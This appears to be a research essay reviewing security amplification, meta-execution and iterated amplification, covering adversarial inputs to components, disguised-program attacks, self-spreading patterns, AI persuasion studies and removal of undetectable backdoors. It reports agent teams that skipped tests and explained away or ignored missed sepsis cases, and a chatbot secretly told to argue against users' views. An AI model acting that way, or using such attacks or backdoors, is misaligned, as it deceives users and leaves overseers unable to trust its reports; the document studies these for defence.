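In a harder version of the problem, the component fails if it even thinks of the phrase. Showing it the sentence one letter at a time would not protect it, because after reading "not playing so", it might consider possible endings, think of "solitaire" and fail. The words have to go to separate components, whose answers have to be abstract enough not to reveal the phrase. For example, "a noun" is a safe answer, but "a card game for one player" might not be if it appears next to "not" and "playing".

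An attacker can also leave the phrase out of the input and try to get a component to produce it. For example, the input could be a story about a woman who has spent the evening alone with a pack of cards and now puts it back in its box. The story doesn't need to contain any of the phrase's three words, but a component that has to say briefly what has changed might write exactly that phrase. Christiano's defence is to have components treat the input with suspicion and randomly vary how they express things, so that nobody outside can dictate their exact words.

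Suppose the component composes its summary in three parts and picks each part at random from five equally good wordings. On average, it will produce any particular combination once in 125 attempts. If three components each write their own summary, two or more of them will produce the phrase only about once in 5,000 times. A majority vote is then useful again, whereas three components that always chose the plainest wording would all fail together.

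The protection weakens over a long computation. If an attacker can force a thousand such summaries, each with its own vote, the chance that at least one vote fails is about 17%. An attacker who can submit the story repeatedly gets the same advantage. The phrase therefore has to be much rarer than one in 125, or the vote much larger. Christiano accepts a limit of this kind. He would give up on a component that failed whenever it saw or thought of the words "one more", because it was not secure enough to start with.

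### An argument that convinces when it should not

The second weakness is that however carefully the system parses an argument's words, some component eventually has to decide whether the argument is good. The components may be good at judging arguments made by people, in the sense that hearing such arguments makes their beliefs more accurate. But if the system has to judge arguments from something more intelligent than a person, some of these may be far more persuasive than they deserve to be. In the extreme case, they could talk a component into almost any position.

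Christiano proposed splitting that decision too. A component would receive the question "Does conclusion [x] follow from premises [a] and [b]?", with all three behind pointers, and would have to work out how to settle a question of that form. It could open all three and rely on intuition, but that would bring back the original danger. Christiano believed that somewhat more abstract procedures exist and that people would trust them more than a direct appeal to intuition. He thought this was an empirical question, which researchers could study through experiments with people without waiting for powerful AI.

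He also needed a reason to think the abstract procedure would be safer. Suppose a trustworthy informant tells you that tomorrow you will hear an argument, evaluate it correctly, and come to believe a bridge is unsafe. You would stop using the bridge today, and hearing the argument itself would give you no further reason to. On this view, something has gone wrong in an evaluation if you would not endorse it once you fully understood how it worked. So the system should examine a record of its own evaluation, with entries such as "I concluded that [x] followed from [a] and [b]."

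A misleading argument can produce a convincing record in two ways. One of the entries may be wrong because something in that step misled the component that answered "yes, it follows". Another round of amplification can then split the step, much as an earlier round split sentences into words. Or every entry may be correct, but the reviewer wrongly concludes that they add up to a good reason.

The second explanation leads to what Christiano calls a fixed point. An attacker might construct an argument that convinces the component, and the component's evaluation of it might also look convincing on review, as might the review of that evaluation, and so on without end. If such an argument exists, it limits how secure amplification can make the system. Suppose the easiest attack at first takes an hour to find and each round of amplification doubles that time, but a thousand hours of searching would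 turn up a fixed-point argument. After ten rounds the easiest other attack takes 1,024 hours to find, so the attacker switches to the fixed point, and further rounds don't make the system any harder to attack.

Christiano was not sure this would be a flaw. An argument that is still convincing at every level of review looks a lot like one that is convincing for good reasons. He found it very hard to think of a plausible counterexample, though he could imagine that one exists.

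However, a reviewer who trusts a certain professor on every subject is a crude counterexample. She accepts a claim because the professor made it, and her record gives that as the reason. When she reviews the record, the reason still seems good to her. An attacker who can get or forge the professor's endorsement can convince her of anything. Christiano's starting agent is a careful person who would not be so naive, but the reviewers at every level are copies of that person, so their agreement cannot expose a mistake they all share. The argument from endorsement does not answer the important question of whether careful people have subtler blind spots of this sort.

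Christiano thought an earlier failure was much more likely. Components might be unable to judge arguments abstractly at all, and would have to go back to reading them whole.

### An intuition that has no parts

Splitting has to stop somewhere, and some of the questions that remain may be ones a person can understand within twenty seconds and answer by intuition, but can't explain at all. Most of these answers may be right, while a few may be wildly unreliable. For example, Christiano suggests that a thought experiment about simulations and torture might upset a person so much that she answers irrationally. An attacker could arrange the input so that the most important steps depend on the questions people answer unreliably.

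The system cannot look inside the intuition, but it can test the intuition's answers and limit their influence. It can ask the question many times with details changed at random, to see whether the answer depends on a particular wording. It can also examine the question through pointers for signs that intuition is unreliable there. If a thought experiment leads a component to report that some action is extraordinarily important, the system can treat that report as one piece of evidence and keep investigating.

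The Monty Hall puzzle shows how varying the details of a problem can expose a mistaken intuition. A prize lies behind one of three doors. You choose a door, and the host, who knows where the prize is, opens another door with nothing behind it. Most people feel that switching to the remaining door makes no difference, but it doubles their chance of winning. The advantage of switching is much easier to see if there are a hundred doors and the host opens ninety-eight. A system that compared the two versions would have a reason to distrust the intuition that switching makes no difference.

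These precautions don't cover the case where an intuition is wrong in every variation. Christiano doubts that anyone would then have grounds for calling it a vulnerability. That seems too quick when the answer can be checked independently. Someone who misjudged every version of the Monty Hall problem would still be wrong, and anyone could confirm this by playing the game a few hundred times. His doubt is more convincing for moral questions and others that can't be checked this way, but on those questions an attacker could also exploit a bad intuition without anyone noticing.

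### Trying it with people

People can act as the components, so the idea is easy to test on a small scale. Christiano spent part of a summer experimenting with meta-execution in a programming project called dwimmer. This made him significantly more optimistic about claims like the ones above, although he was still undecided about whether the method would soon be useful for automating programming. He reported a general impression without measurements, which is weak evidence about capability and almost no evidence about attacks.

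He also gained confidence from a game in which one person names a task that seems impossible to split and the other tries to split it. He found it very hard to get stuck. When a correspondent gave him an ambiguous sentence about undisciplined children who could not sit still, he showed how components could divide it into phrases, list possible meanings for each, and compare how plausible the combinations were. But he thought the system would have to go much deeper to find the second meaning, perhaps by searching a very large database of ordinary usage. The game tests only whether somebody can think of a way to split a task, not whether the system can carry it out correctly or handle an input that someone has designed to cause trouble.

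Christiano suggested a more direct test of security. The experimenters choose a simple idea, and people acting as components try to make decisions about an input without any of them encountering that idea, even when an opponent has written the input to force it on them. This would test something close to the phrase problem, with a harmless idea in place of the dangerous phrase. He still expected it to be hard to tell whether meta-execution improved security overall. He thought the largest uncertainty was whether meta-execution could work at all without losing the components' good intentions.

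### Harmless steps in a harmful program

*Prize for probable problems* (Christiano, 2018) offered $10,000 for the best evidence that Christiano's approach to AI safety was doomed. Christiano awarded $3,000 of it to Eric Langlois for an objection to meta-execution. Langlois accepted that showing each component very little makes it harder to corrupt, but he worried that the system as a whole might remain easy to attack.

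The objection starts from the fact that meta-execution is Turing complete, so a suitable arrangement of messages can carry out any computation that a computer can. Ought counts this as a strength because it means that splitting up the work does not in principle limit what a group can compute. A group of people could imitate a computer, with each person carrying out one step and seeing only one position in its memory.

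Langlois described how an attacker could exploit this. Suppose an attacker's message contains a disguised program, and the components end up running it as they try to interpret the message. One of them reads "The current rule is [p] and the current symbol is 1. What comes next?", looks up the rule, and correctly answers "0". Thousands of others do much the same. Each component answers a harmless question honestly, but the attacker has chosen the output of the whole system without having to find a bad input for any component.

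A system that can run any program does not have to run the ones it finds in its input. For example, a calculator program on an ordinary computer won't execute text that somebody pastes into it. Langlois acknowledged the distinction but thought it hard to maintain in practice, because systems tend to become Turing complete by accident. He pointed to return-oriented programming, in which an attacker gains a little control over the order in which a program's existing fragments execute and uses it to combine them into a new program, without writing any of the code that runs. Langlois suspected that any group able to answer general questions would give attackers similar opportunities.

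Unlike a fragment of code, a person or a language model can refuse to go along with something suspicious, but only if they recognise it. William Saunders, another participant in the discussion, added that limiting what each component sees may make it harder for the system to detect and avoid malicious inputs. Somebody who read the attacker's whole message might see at once that it was a program, but somebody who reads only one rule and one symbol cannot. Meta-execution may therefore make the group less secure even as it makes each component more secure.

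Ought describes a partial remedy, a command that gives a component a pointer to the record of the entire computation. The component can then ask others to examine the record, for instance to find out whether the system has run an unusually large search. But the record is far too big for any one component to read, so components have to study it in pieces too. A group of components that could do this well might not have needed the remedy, and Ought acknowledges that the task may be difficult for the same reasons that any complex problem is difficult to solve in pieces.

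The objection is an analogy and does not prove that meta-execution fails. Christiano described it as an intuition pump for why security amplification is likely to be harder than it looks. But it undermines the simplest hope, which is that a group is safe as long as every component reads only what it can handle.

### What Christiano gave up

In a note he later added to his original proposal, Christiano wrote that he still found the basic approach to security amplification plausible, but now considered it clear that meta-execution "on its own can't work". He did not explain why. In the discussion under *Prize for probable problems*, he recalled a comment that had changed his thinking about security amplification. It had ruled out some lines of argument and forced him to lower his overall goals, but he believed a slightly different form of the scheme was still viable.

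The comment was probably about skills that cannot be split. *Universality and security amplification* illustrates this problem with an example from Wei Dai. A person who has learned to translate from thousands of examples may be able to translate a sentence when she sees it but not explain how, so she cannot divide the job among people who each see one word. Meta-execution loses this skill if no component may read the whole sentence, but if a component may do so whenever the task seems to require it, an attacker can put a whole sentence in front of a component.

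Christiano proposed to keep splitting tasks anyway. He accepted that translations would get worse, and that after enough rounds the system might know no French at all and could only give advice such as consulting a dictionary. He would replace the careful person at the bottom of the tree with what he called an "impoverished overseer", able to respond only to something like the billion most common queries. This restriction is the core of low-bandwidth oversight, in which each component can receive only inputs from a set small enough to check.

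The original proposal let each component decide how much of its input to open. The revised one removes that choice, and the group may lose some of its members' abilities as a result. Christiano hoped that enough of these restricted components could still reason their way to any level of intelligence, and could recover lost skills by learning from books and human experts, at some risk of being misled. The plan also requires that components can always divide a dangerous query into simpler ones and that the simplest queries are safe, so Christiano needed a way to measure a query's complexity.

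## The argument that every query can be split into safer ones

Christiano wanted a measure of complexity because he had an argument that needed one. A query, in this argument, is anything that somebody can ask a component in a text conversation. If a group can always answer a complicated query by splitting it into less complicated ones, and if the simplest queries are all safe, then nobody in the group has to read anything dangerous. He listed what he would need to make this work:

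- a procedure for splitting queries, for which he proposed meta-execution, since pointers let a component work on a query without reading all of it
- a measure of complexity, written k(Q) for a query Q
- a reason to believe that the group can split every query above some base level k⁰ into strictly simpler ones
- a reason to believe that the queries at the base level are safe
- a reason to believe that a group of corrigible members is itself corrigible

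The simplest attack on a single member has complexity kᴬ, which is higher than k⁰ if the base queries are safe. Suppose that kᴬ is 40 units and that one round of splitting makes a query 5 units simpler. A message of complexity 44 may contain an attack that would work on a person who read it whole, but the group splits it into pieces of complexity 39 or less, which are too simple to be attacks. The simplest attack on the group therefore has a complexity of at least 45. Building a group out of such groups raises this minimum to 50, and so on, until any remaining attack is too complex for anyone to find.

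The main attraction of this argument is that it works even if nobody knows what the attacks look like. But it fails if any item on the list fails, and Christiano considered several of them unsettled.

### Complexity as rarity

To define complexity, Christiano imagines that somebody asks him to pick a query at random. He considers all the strategies he could use that are not actively evil, chooses one of them, and follows it. He might type a random string 5% of the time, for example, or ask about an event in his own life 2% of the time. He might also divide all possible questions into a hierarchy and flip a coin at each branch. If μ(Q) is the probability that this process produces Q, then

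k(Q) = −log μ(Q).

With logarithms to base 2, complexity is measured in bits. A query that would come up once in 1,024 draws has a complexity of 10 bits, and one that would come up once in a billion draws has about 30. Each extra bit doubles the number of draws, so gaining 5 bits per round, as in the example above, would make an attack 32 times rarer each round. This fits Christiano's requirement that each round multiply the difficulty of an attack.

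An attacker may choose among many messages instead of always sending the same one, so Christiano also defines the complexity of a distribution η over queries, as the largest value of log(η(Q)/μ(Q)) for any query Q. Suppose an attacker picks at random from a thousand messages, each of which would come up once in a billion draws from μ. Each message alone has a complexity of 30 bits. The attacker sends each one a thousandth of the time, which is a million times its rate under μ, so the strategy has a complexity of only 20 bits. This is the right answer because about one draw in a million from μ would produce some message on the list. Christiano thought it might be better still to ignore a small share of the distribution, so that one extremely rare message could not determine the result.

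Like any measure based on rarity, k(Q) is an imperfect guide to difficulty. The process leaves out evil strategies, so an attack is rare under μ partly because nobody in the thought experiment is trying to write one. A practised blackmailer can take just a minute to write a threat that the process would almost never produce. A high k(Q) also gives little protection against an attacker who can learn from failed attempts, like one who works out the twelve-letter string one letter at a time.

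### When a piece is simpler than the whole

Christiano supposes that, half the time, his random process works by drawing a random query, starting to answer it, and returning one of the subqueries that come up. A subquery therefore gains some probability from every query that could lead to it.

Let Q′ be a subquery, let Q₁, Q₂ and so on be all its possible parents, and suppose that each parent has N subqueries. The process chooses this strategy with probability ½, draws parent Qᵢ with probability μ(Qᵢ), and picks Q′ from that parent's subqueries with probability 1/N. Other strategies may produce Q′ as well, so

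μ(Q′) ≥ [μ(Q₁) + μ(Q₂) + …] / 2N.

Q′ is simpler than its actual parent Q if μ(Q′) is greater than μ(Q). The inequality guarantees this whenever Q accounts for less than 1/(2N) of the total probability of all possible parents. If N is 16, someone who saw only the subquery would have to have less than a 1 in 32 chance of guessing its parent. Since 32 is 2⁵, about 5 bits of information about the parent must be missing from the subquery.

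Christiano's example is the subquery "When did [a] happen?" It could come from "Was [a] a cause of the Great Depression?", "Was [a] a consequence of the Spanish flu?", or many other questions. If there are M equally likely parents, the subquery is simpler than its parent by at least log₂(M/2N) bits, where N is the number of subqueries. With 16 subqueries, this lower bound is about 1.6 bits for 100 possible parents and 5 bits for 1,024. For only 20 possible parents it is negative, so it doesn't guarantee that the subquery is simpler.

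If each level of splitting removes 5 bits, a 100-bit query needs 15 levels to get down to 25 bits. With 16 subqueries at each split, the bottom level alone would contain about a billion billion queries. Nobody could run that tree directly, so the scheme still needs distillation between rounds.

The guarantee fails when a subquery reveals its parent query. "What kind of word is 'solitaire'?" could come from any sentence that contains the word, but "Is the writer of the letter about the missing solitaire cards threatening me?" could come from very few queries, so splitting it off may achieve nothing. Christiano notes that the guarantee is easier to meet when the incoming queries vary a lot, because each subquery then has more possible parents. But an attacker can look for a message whose natural pieces are all distinctive, and needs to find only one query above the base level that the group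 can't split successfully.

Christiano wrote that his definition could not be the right one and that he expected somebody to find a better one. He thought a better version would require the links from queries to subqueries to form a small-set expander, a network in which every small set of points has many connections to points outside it. Without that property, a small cluster of strange queries might lead only to one another, and splitting them could continue indefinitely without producing an ordinary query.

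A participant in the discussion under *Prize for probable problems* raised a practical form of this worry. A question that has passed down through several levels may be very unlike anything in the training data of the component that receives it. Christiano replied that splitting has to reduce unfamiliar material to familiar subtasks after enough steps. He agreed that this requires a guarantee about queries that nobody can sample yet, because only a later, more capable system will produce them. He thought this was clearly hard, but significantly easier than the whole problem of making an AI system safe.

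### A hundred million queries

Whether the simplest queries are safe depends on who answers them. Christiano has in mind a thoughtful AI researcher or futurist whom colleagues have briefed on every danger they can think of. The answers at the bottom of the tree do not have to be correct. In the prize discussion, he said that a wrong guess about what the user wants is tolerable, as long as the system treats it as a guess and does nothing that would be irreversibly bad if the guess were wrong.

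Christiano also proposed a test in which people try to write dangerous queries. Someone who writes a query every 30 seconds, 40 hours a week, produces about 200,000 in a year, so writing 100 million would take one person about 500 years. He expects people who are trying to write dangerous queries to find attacks between 10 and 1,000 times as often as they would with random ones. An equivalent search would then take one person between six months and 50 years, which a team of testers could manage.

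Christiano would be surprised if such a search found an attack on a careful overseer, and if it did, he thought people could probably strengthen the overseer. He felt fairly safe assuming that 10⁸ random queries would contain no attack, and quite unsafe assuming the same of 10³⁰. He did not know where between those numbers attacks would start to appear.

In bits, that range runs from about 27 to about 100. If 100 million random queries contain no attack, then with 95% confidence attacks make up fewer than 3 in 100 million. Any single query more common than that would be safe, which covers complexities up to about 25 bits rather than 27. But Christiano also wanted people at the bottom of the tree who could respond to the billion most common queries. The rarest of those have a complexity of 30 bits or more, beyond what the search covers. Somebody would have to check them individually or find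 a reason to think they resemble the rest.

If the components are language models, each new model needs its own search, since a string of characters that is meaningless to a person can defeat a model. The search would take much less effort, however, because a program can query a model continuously.

David Udell, who studied the problem as a doctoral student in philosophy, doubts that people are safe even from short texts. Political manifestos have led many readers to abandon their goals, so texts with that power exist at book length. He found it much harder to imagine one of 280 characters, but would not rule it out, because people have read only a tiny fraction of the possible texts of that length. One of his critics pointed out that the first 280 characters only have to make the reader ask a question whose answer continues the argument.

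### How easily text moves people

Two experiments from 2026 measured how far conversation with an AI system shifts people's opinions. They show what makes text influential and what limits its influence. However, a changed opinion about policy is much milder than the failures Christiano feared, and it may be reasonable.

In *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue*, Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues (2026) asked people in Britain to rate a policy from 0 to 100, discuss it by text with an AI system or a human persuader, and rate it again. Compared with a chat on a neutral subject, the AI systems moved people about 14 points towards the assigned position, and elite competitive debaters moved them about 8 points. None of the 275 human persuaders in the first two studies was more persuasive than the AI average. Among people who had opposed the policy, 48% supported it after talking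 with AI.

The researchers then limited an AI system to messages of about 50 words, sent no faster than a person could write them. It made about 12 checkable claims per conversation, down from about 37, and its effect fell by about 4 points, to the level of specially coached debaters. This somewhat supports the idea that people are safer when they read less, but the short messages kept roughly 70% of the effect. The conversations typically lasted six exchanges and 14 minutes. A component may read only one line before finishing its work, and nobody tested anything that brief.

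Careful reading did not protect people much from falsehoods. Whether listeners felt lied to had almost no connection with how inaccurate the persuader's claims were, and false claims persuaded about as well as true ones. The effect of the AI conversations shrank from 12.9 points to 1.9 after five to ten months. That is reassuring about elections, but a component does its damage within minutes, so only the immediate effect matters here.

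An AI system influenced people far less when it had to wait for a suitable moment to argue. Velez, Nikolovski and Kalla (2026), in *Eight weeks of stealth AI persuasion has little effect on political views*, recruited 3,160 American voters to use a chatbot for everyday tasks. For some of them, the chatbot had secret instructions to argue against their view on a universal basic income whenever the subject fitted naturally into a conversation. Eight weeks of this moved support for a specific proposal by an estimated 1 percentage point, compared with 21 points after one conversation in which a chatbot argued openly.

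Much of the difference came from whether the message reached users at all. In the secret condition, 40% of users never had a conversation that mentioned basic income, even after Velez and colleagues added news stories and conversation prompts about economics to give the topic more chances to come up. An attacker in a decomposed system faces a similar obstacle, because other components control what each component reads. The experiment therefore supports defences that keep an attack from reaching anyone, but gives little reason to trust people to withstand one that does.

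Both experiments report averages, but the value of kᴬ depends on the single worst query. A sentence that unhinged one reader in a million would not show up in either set of results. The participants were also members of the public who had not been briefed or warned, so the results provide little evidence about the careful researcher whom Christiano would put at the bottom of the tree.

### Corrigible members, harmful group

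Even if every query can be split and every base query is safe, the group can still fail. Christiano called it an important open question whether a group of corrigible members is itself corrigible, and he saw two main ways it might not be.

Two innocent questions, one about what the user wants and one about how best to achieve it, can add up to the pursuit of a fixed goal. Eric Langlois described a similar case in his prize entry. A person using the system will be tempted to ask "What would this action lead to?", then "How good is that outcome?", and to repeat the pair for one action after another. Each question is sensible, but together they make a search. If there are outcomes that people misjudge, a long enough search will find them. Langlois did not think anyone could write rules that would stop a person from building such searches by accident.

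Christiano thought a sufficiently paranoid person could conceivably already avoid the dangerous kinds of optimisation, but he mainly hoped that researchers would develop a better theory of them. This is a large concession, because the rest of the argument requires only that members be careful and well-meaning.

The other danger is that some patterns of behaviour spread through the group better than others. A large group that runs for a long time in effect selects for those patterns, and one of them might start pursuing its own goals. Christiano thought that reliability and security amplification could probably deal with this if they were applied to whole groups as well as to individuals, but he found the problem confusing and lacked the tools to analyse it.

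Langlois's better-known objection is that an attacker's message might get the group to run a disguised program. Each step of such a program is a query with countless possible parents, so Christiano's definition ranks it among the simplest queries. Low complexity therefore does not guarantee safety, because the attacker controls the program's result even though every step counts as simple.

Very simple operations are enough for this. Langlois cited a demonstration that a single processor instruction, which only copies data from one place to another, can carry out any computation.

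Another participant in the prize discussion described a delayed attack. The attacker gives an early, weak model inputs that improve it at its present task but slightly distort its picture of the world. The distortion has no noticeable effect until ten rounds later, when the system is far more capable and the distortion begins to steer its behaviour. Testing each round before starting the next would not reveal such an attack, because the system would not behave badly until the end. The participant offered this as an intuition and gave no example of a distortion that would survive ten rounds of retraining.

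Christiano later tried to describe what a group needs to keep control of the processes inside it. *Towards formalizing universality* calls a question-answering system ascription universal if it is better informed than any particular simpler computation. Roughly, if some process within such a system worked out that a plan was harmful, the system as a whole would also have that information and could give it to its users. Christiano believes that the safety of iterated amplification largely depends on whether HCH, the ideal tree of people consulting copies of themselves, has this property.

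### Patterns that spread without an attacker

Charlie Steiner, another writer on AI alignment, thinks the comparison with attacks is somewhat misleading for HCH. Very few strings of text would make a person malfunction, and if nobody is searching for them, one will probably never appear in the tree. He worries more about what he calls attractors, which are sets of messages where a person who reads one will probably write another. For example, a sad message may lead its reader to write something sad. A person who receives a problem framed in a certain way may pass on the framing with the problem, and a person who receives a very funny joke may be unable to resist sharing it.

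To last, a pattern must repair itself. If one person passes it on imperfectly, the next person's natural reactions must restore it. A sequence of flashing lights that brainwashed people into copying it would be a poor attractor, because a small copying error would destroy it. Steiner expects the strongest attractors to look like exaggerated versions of ordinary human nature. They can do harm without being malicious, because if they shape the tree's answers, those answers will reflect human weaknesses instead of good reasoning.

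A small calculation shows why depth matters. In a tree where each person consults three others, there are 3ᵈ people d levels below the top. Suppose that each of them starts a certain pattern with probability p, and that everyone above passes it upwards with probability r. The expected number of copies that reach the final answer from that level is then

p(3r)ᵈ.

A deeper tree is safer if r is below one third, because patterns die out on the way up, and less safe if r is above one third. With p at one in 10,000 and ten levels, a pattern that people pass on 90% of the time reaches the top about twice per run on average, while one that they pass on 30% of the time reaches it about once in 30,000 runs. No individual message has to be complex or strange in either case, so k(Q) would not distinguish them.

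One reader defended the tree by arguing that ideas also pass from person to person and from year to year in ordinary science, so if attractors ruin a faithful imitation of researchers, they should ruin the researchers too. Steiner agreed that people have attractors, but replied that everyone in the tree is the same person, so a pattern that affects one will affect the others. He added that they exchange far less information than a person carries over from one day to the next. Steiner described his list of attractors as speculation, and no experiment has measured how well such patterns survive.

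Udell first thought about the problem in terms of attacks, but came to agree with Steiner that they matter less if the tree does not create its own adversaries. The tree might still create one by accident. In one of his examples, a person in the tree runs a powerful theorem-proving program, and it returns a valid proof that somebody will torture copies of him unless he acts in a certain way. Udell would give people a rulebook that forbids unlimited searches of this kind, and would have a second set of components check the first for signs of trouble, which would roughly double the resources needed. He reports Christiano's intuition that such measures will outpace the dangers as the system grows, because people design the measures deliberately, while the dangers arise by accident.

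Wei Dai pointed out that this holds only if the system has no adversaries. A hostile AI elsewhere could search for a message that looks innocent but leads some part of the tree to produce a dangerous question. The danger would then be as deliberate as the defence, so Christiano's reason for optimism would no longer apply. Udell replied that he had imagined a world where no such adversary had access to the tree yet. That may be true of a closed research project, but not of a system that reads messages from strangers. Security amplification is meant for the second case, so Wei Dai's objection matters more here than Steiner's reassurance about rare strings. Steiner's attractors are a problem in both cases.

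### Teams that act less safely than one agent

Another reader of Steiner's argument worried less about infectious ideas than about ordinary bureaucracy, since HCH is in effect an enormous bureaucracy. Experimental evidence now supports that concern. In *Aligning AI Teams*, Srinivasan, Matthews and colleagues (2026) gave the same jobs to a single AI agent and to a team of nine agents running on the same model. One agent on the team managed the project, split it into eight parts, and gave each part to a different agent.

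In one job, the agents had to write a program that decides which hospital patients to treat for sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. The program was supposed to catch at least 95% of cases and keep the average cost at or below $1,000 per patient. Even a perfect program that met the first target would have cost at least $1,445 per patient, so the agents had to decide which target to prioritize.

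The teams usually gave up more safety than the single agents did. With Anthropic's Mythos Preview, the detection rate for sepsis was 59 percentage points lower in the team's program than in the single agent's. The gap was 36 points for Claude Opus 4.7 and only about 1 point for the less capable Sonnet 4.6. But more capable models did not always have wider gaps. In recommending news articles while keeping out misinformation, Mythos Preview had the smallest gap of the five models, at 3 points, compared with 12 to 17 for the others.

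Srinivasan and colleagues traced much of the sepsis result to diffusion of responsibility, the tendency of people in a crowd to leave a problem to somebody else. Agents in teams were less likely to test the finished program on real data, and so less likely to discover that it was missing patients. When they did, they more often explained the problem away, ignored it, or left it to another agent. Statistically, these differences in testing, discovery and repair accounted for 84% of the average gap between single agents and teams. The same differences explained the news results much less clearly.

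Nobody attacked these teams, and all their members ran on models that behaved more safely when they worked alone. The result is direct evidence against the simplest form of the group premise, that good members are enough. A defender could reply that the members were at fault, because corrigibility includes helping people notice mistakes and a truly corrigible agent would have spoken up. If so, developers would have to test for corrigibility inside the team, because watching the agent work alone would not reveal the fault. The experiments used only Anthropic's models, and the researchers took the single agent's choice as the standard of safe behaviour.

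Having agents review one another's work often failed to close the gap, even when they were told to look for safety problems. A shared group chat often failed too. The most reliable remedy was to write down the safety goals for the whole system and appoint one agent as safety lead, responsible for the finished program and free to change any part of it.

That remedy is hard to combine with meta-execution, in which no component sees the whole of anything. It also gives an attacker an obvious target. An attack on one coder in the original team might spoil one part of the program, but an attack that reached the safety lead could change all of it.

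## Guarantees when bad inputs are few but unknown

The arguments so far don't prove that a group is harder to attack than its members, but such a proof exists for some mathematical functions. In 1990 Manuel Blum, Michael Luby and Ronitt Rubinfeld published a way to turn a program that is always wrong on some inputs into one that is almost always right on every input. The method doesn't require knowing which inputs the original program gets wrong.

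### A program that corrects its own errors

The method works for linear functions, which satisfy f(x + y) = f(x) + f(y). One example is f(x) = 7x, where only the last three digits of each number count. Suppose a program P is meant to compute this function but gives wrong answers on 10 of the 1,000 possible inputs, including 123, for which it returns 5 instead of 861.

To find f(123) anyway, draw a random number r from 0 to 999 and compute

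P(x + r) − P(r).

If r is 640, the two calls are P(763), which returns 341, and P(640), which returns 480. The difference is −139, which wraps around to 861. This is the right answer for the input 123, although P never received that input.

Both r and x + r are equally likely to be any of the 1,000 numbers, whatever x is, so P(r) and P(x + r) are each wrong 1% of the time. The chance that at least one of them is wrong is therefore at most 2%. A majority vote over eleven tries, each with a fresh r, is wrong less than once in 30 million runs.

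Knowing all ten bad inputs doesn't help an attacker, who has to choose x before the program draws r. Whatever x is, the program's calls are spread evenly over the same 1,000 numbers. Voting cannot fix an input that fools every copy, but here the random number makes failures random, and voting can fix those. This is more than Christiano asked for, since no attack exists.

The guarantee fails if the attacker can predict r. If the program always used r = 640, an attacker could pick an x for which x + 640 is a bad input. P must also answer each call independently of earlier ones, because otherwise its bad inputs are not a fixed set. Finally, fewer than a quarter of P's inputs must be bad. Above a quarter, a single try can fail more than half the time, and taking a vote would then make a wrong answer more likely.

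How widely the calls are spread also matters. *Oblivious Defense in ML Models* (Goldwasser, Shafer and colleagues, 2024) illustrates self-correction with a program that adds two numbers, x and y, and is wrong on 15% of all pairs. The corrected version draws a random u, asks the program for x + u and y − u, and then asks it to add the two results. Each attempt makes three calls, so it fails at most about 45% of the time, which is low enough for a vote over many attempts to work.

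This example assumes that the bad pairs are scattered at random. An attacker who could choose them would need far fewer. If the program were wrong on every pair that starts with x, the first call would always go wrong, and with a thousand possible numbers, those pairs make up only one in a thousand. The linear example doesn't have this weakness, because each of its calls can be on any input.

### Removing a backdoor that nobody can detect

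A backdoor is a flaw that somebody hides in a model so that it behaves normally until an input contains a particular trigger. Goldwasser and colleagues imagine a tax authority that buys a model to flag fraudulent returns. The model is 90% accurate, but for a fee, its developer tells tax evaders how to alter a detail of their return, such as writing "133 E 64th St." for "133 East 64th Street", so that the model approves it.

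It may be impossible to find the backdoor. In 2022 Goldwasser and three co-authors proved that in some cases a developer can plant one that no efficient test will detect, unless the tester can also break standard encryption. The later work aims to remove backdoors without detecting them, which it compares to washing one's hands: this removes any germs and does no harm if there are none.

The buyer has to know that the model is accurate on average, which is easy to check on a random sample of cases. The buyer must also assume that the true answers roughly follow some known kind of pattern, but does not have to assume that the developer is honest. The method guarantees that the answers will be essentially the same whichever accurate model the developer supplied, though not that every answer is correct. The developer therefore cannot use the model to favour or punish particular people.

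Suppose the true answer is close to a linear function of n measurements, and the attacker picks the case x\* that the buyer will ask about. The method from 1990 does not carry over directly, because real measurements do not wrap around. If the buyer draws a random case u and also asks about x\* − u, the second case depends on the attacker's choice, so it may fall where the attacker has corrupted the model or outside the range of possible cases.

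Goldwasser and colleagues instead draw two random cases that lie on a straight line with x\*. They choose the distances along the line so that each case, on its own, is equally likely to be anywhere in the range. The model is therefore probably right about both. The buyer extrapolates linearly from the two answers to x\*, repeats this with new cases, and takes the median result.

Extending a line magnifies small errors. To get an answer within 1 unit for a case with 100 measurements, the buyer needs a model accurate to within 1/2,000 of a unit on most cases. The number of calls to the model does not grow with the number of measurements, whereas the number of examples needed to learn the function from scratch does. The method also works for polynomials, but the loss of accuracy grows very quickly with the polynomial's degree. The researchers prove that much of this loss is unavoidable, because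 two polynomials can be almost equal on nearly all cases and still differ widely on one.

A second method produces a whole clean model at once. It applies to functions of yes-or-no inputs. Every such function is a weighted sum of parities, each of which records whether the number of yeses among certain inputs is odd or even. If every parity that matters has a large weight, any accurate model must include them all. A known algorithm can therefore find these parities by querying the model, and the buyer then measures their weights on independent data. Any accurate model would produce the same list of parities, so the developer has no influence on the result. The method covers shallow decision trees, and for some of these it is fast even though researchers conjecture that learning from examples alone would be slow.

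A more familiar defence, randomised smoothing, asks the model about many inputs close to x\* and combines the answers. Goldwasser and colleagues point out that a malicious developer targeting a particular input can corrupt the model's answers on all the inputs near it without noticeably affecting average accuracy. The same limit seems to apply to Christiano's suggestion of repeating a question with its details changed at random. All the versions are still close to the original question, so the tactic is more like smoothing than self-correction. It helps if a flaw depends on the exact wording, but not if the flaw covers the whole subject.

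Christiano also worked on backdoors. In a 2024 paper, he and three co-authors studied a game in which the attacker chooses the true function and the input is random. In Goldwasser and colleagues' version, the attacker picks the input but has no control over the true answers. This is closer to security amplification, where the attacker also picks the input. Neither paper settles how far such defences extend. The UK AI Security Institute's research agenda *Computational Complexity Theory* lists when defence against backdoors is possible as an open problem.

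### What ordinary questions lack

Self-correction depends on random self-reducibility. A function has this property if its answer for any input can be computed from its answers for random inputs, none of which reveals anything about the original input by itself. Someone who saw only the call P(763) could not tell whether the user had asked about 123 or any other number.

This is an extreme form of what Christiano wanted from splitting. His argument about the measure μ needed each subquery to have many possible parents, and in the linear example every input is an equally likely parent of every call. Ordinary questions are far from this ideal. The answers for two other contracts drawn at random don't help answer "Is this contract safe to sign?" The useful subquestions, such as what clause 4 means and whether it conflicts with clause 9, all come from this contract, and whoever wrote it could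 plan for them.

Goldwasser and colleagues prove a corresponding limit. If the true answers follow no pattern, then querying a model about some inputs reveals nothing about the others, and removing a backdoor is no easier than learning from scratch. The answers to questions about contracts do follow patterns, which is why people can study law, but nobody has found a rule that recovers the answer to one such question from the answers to random others.

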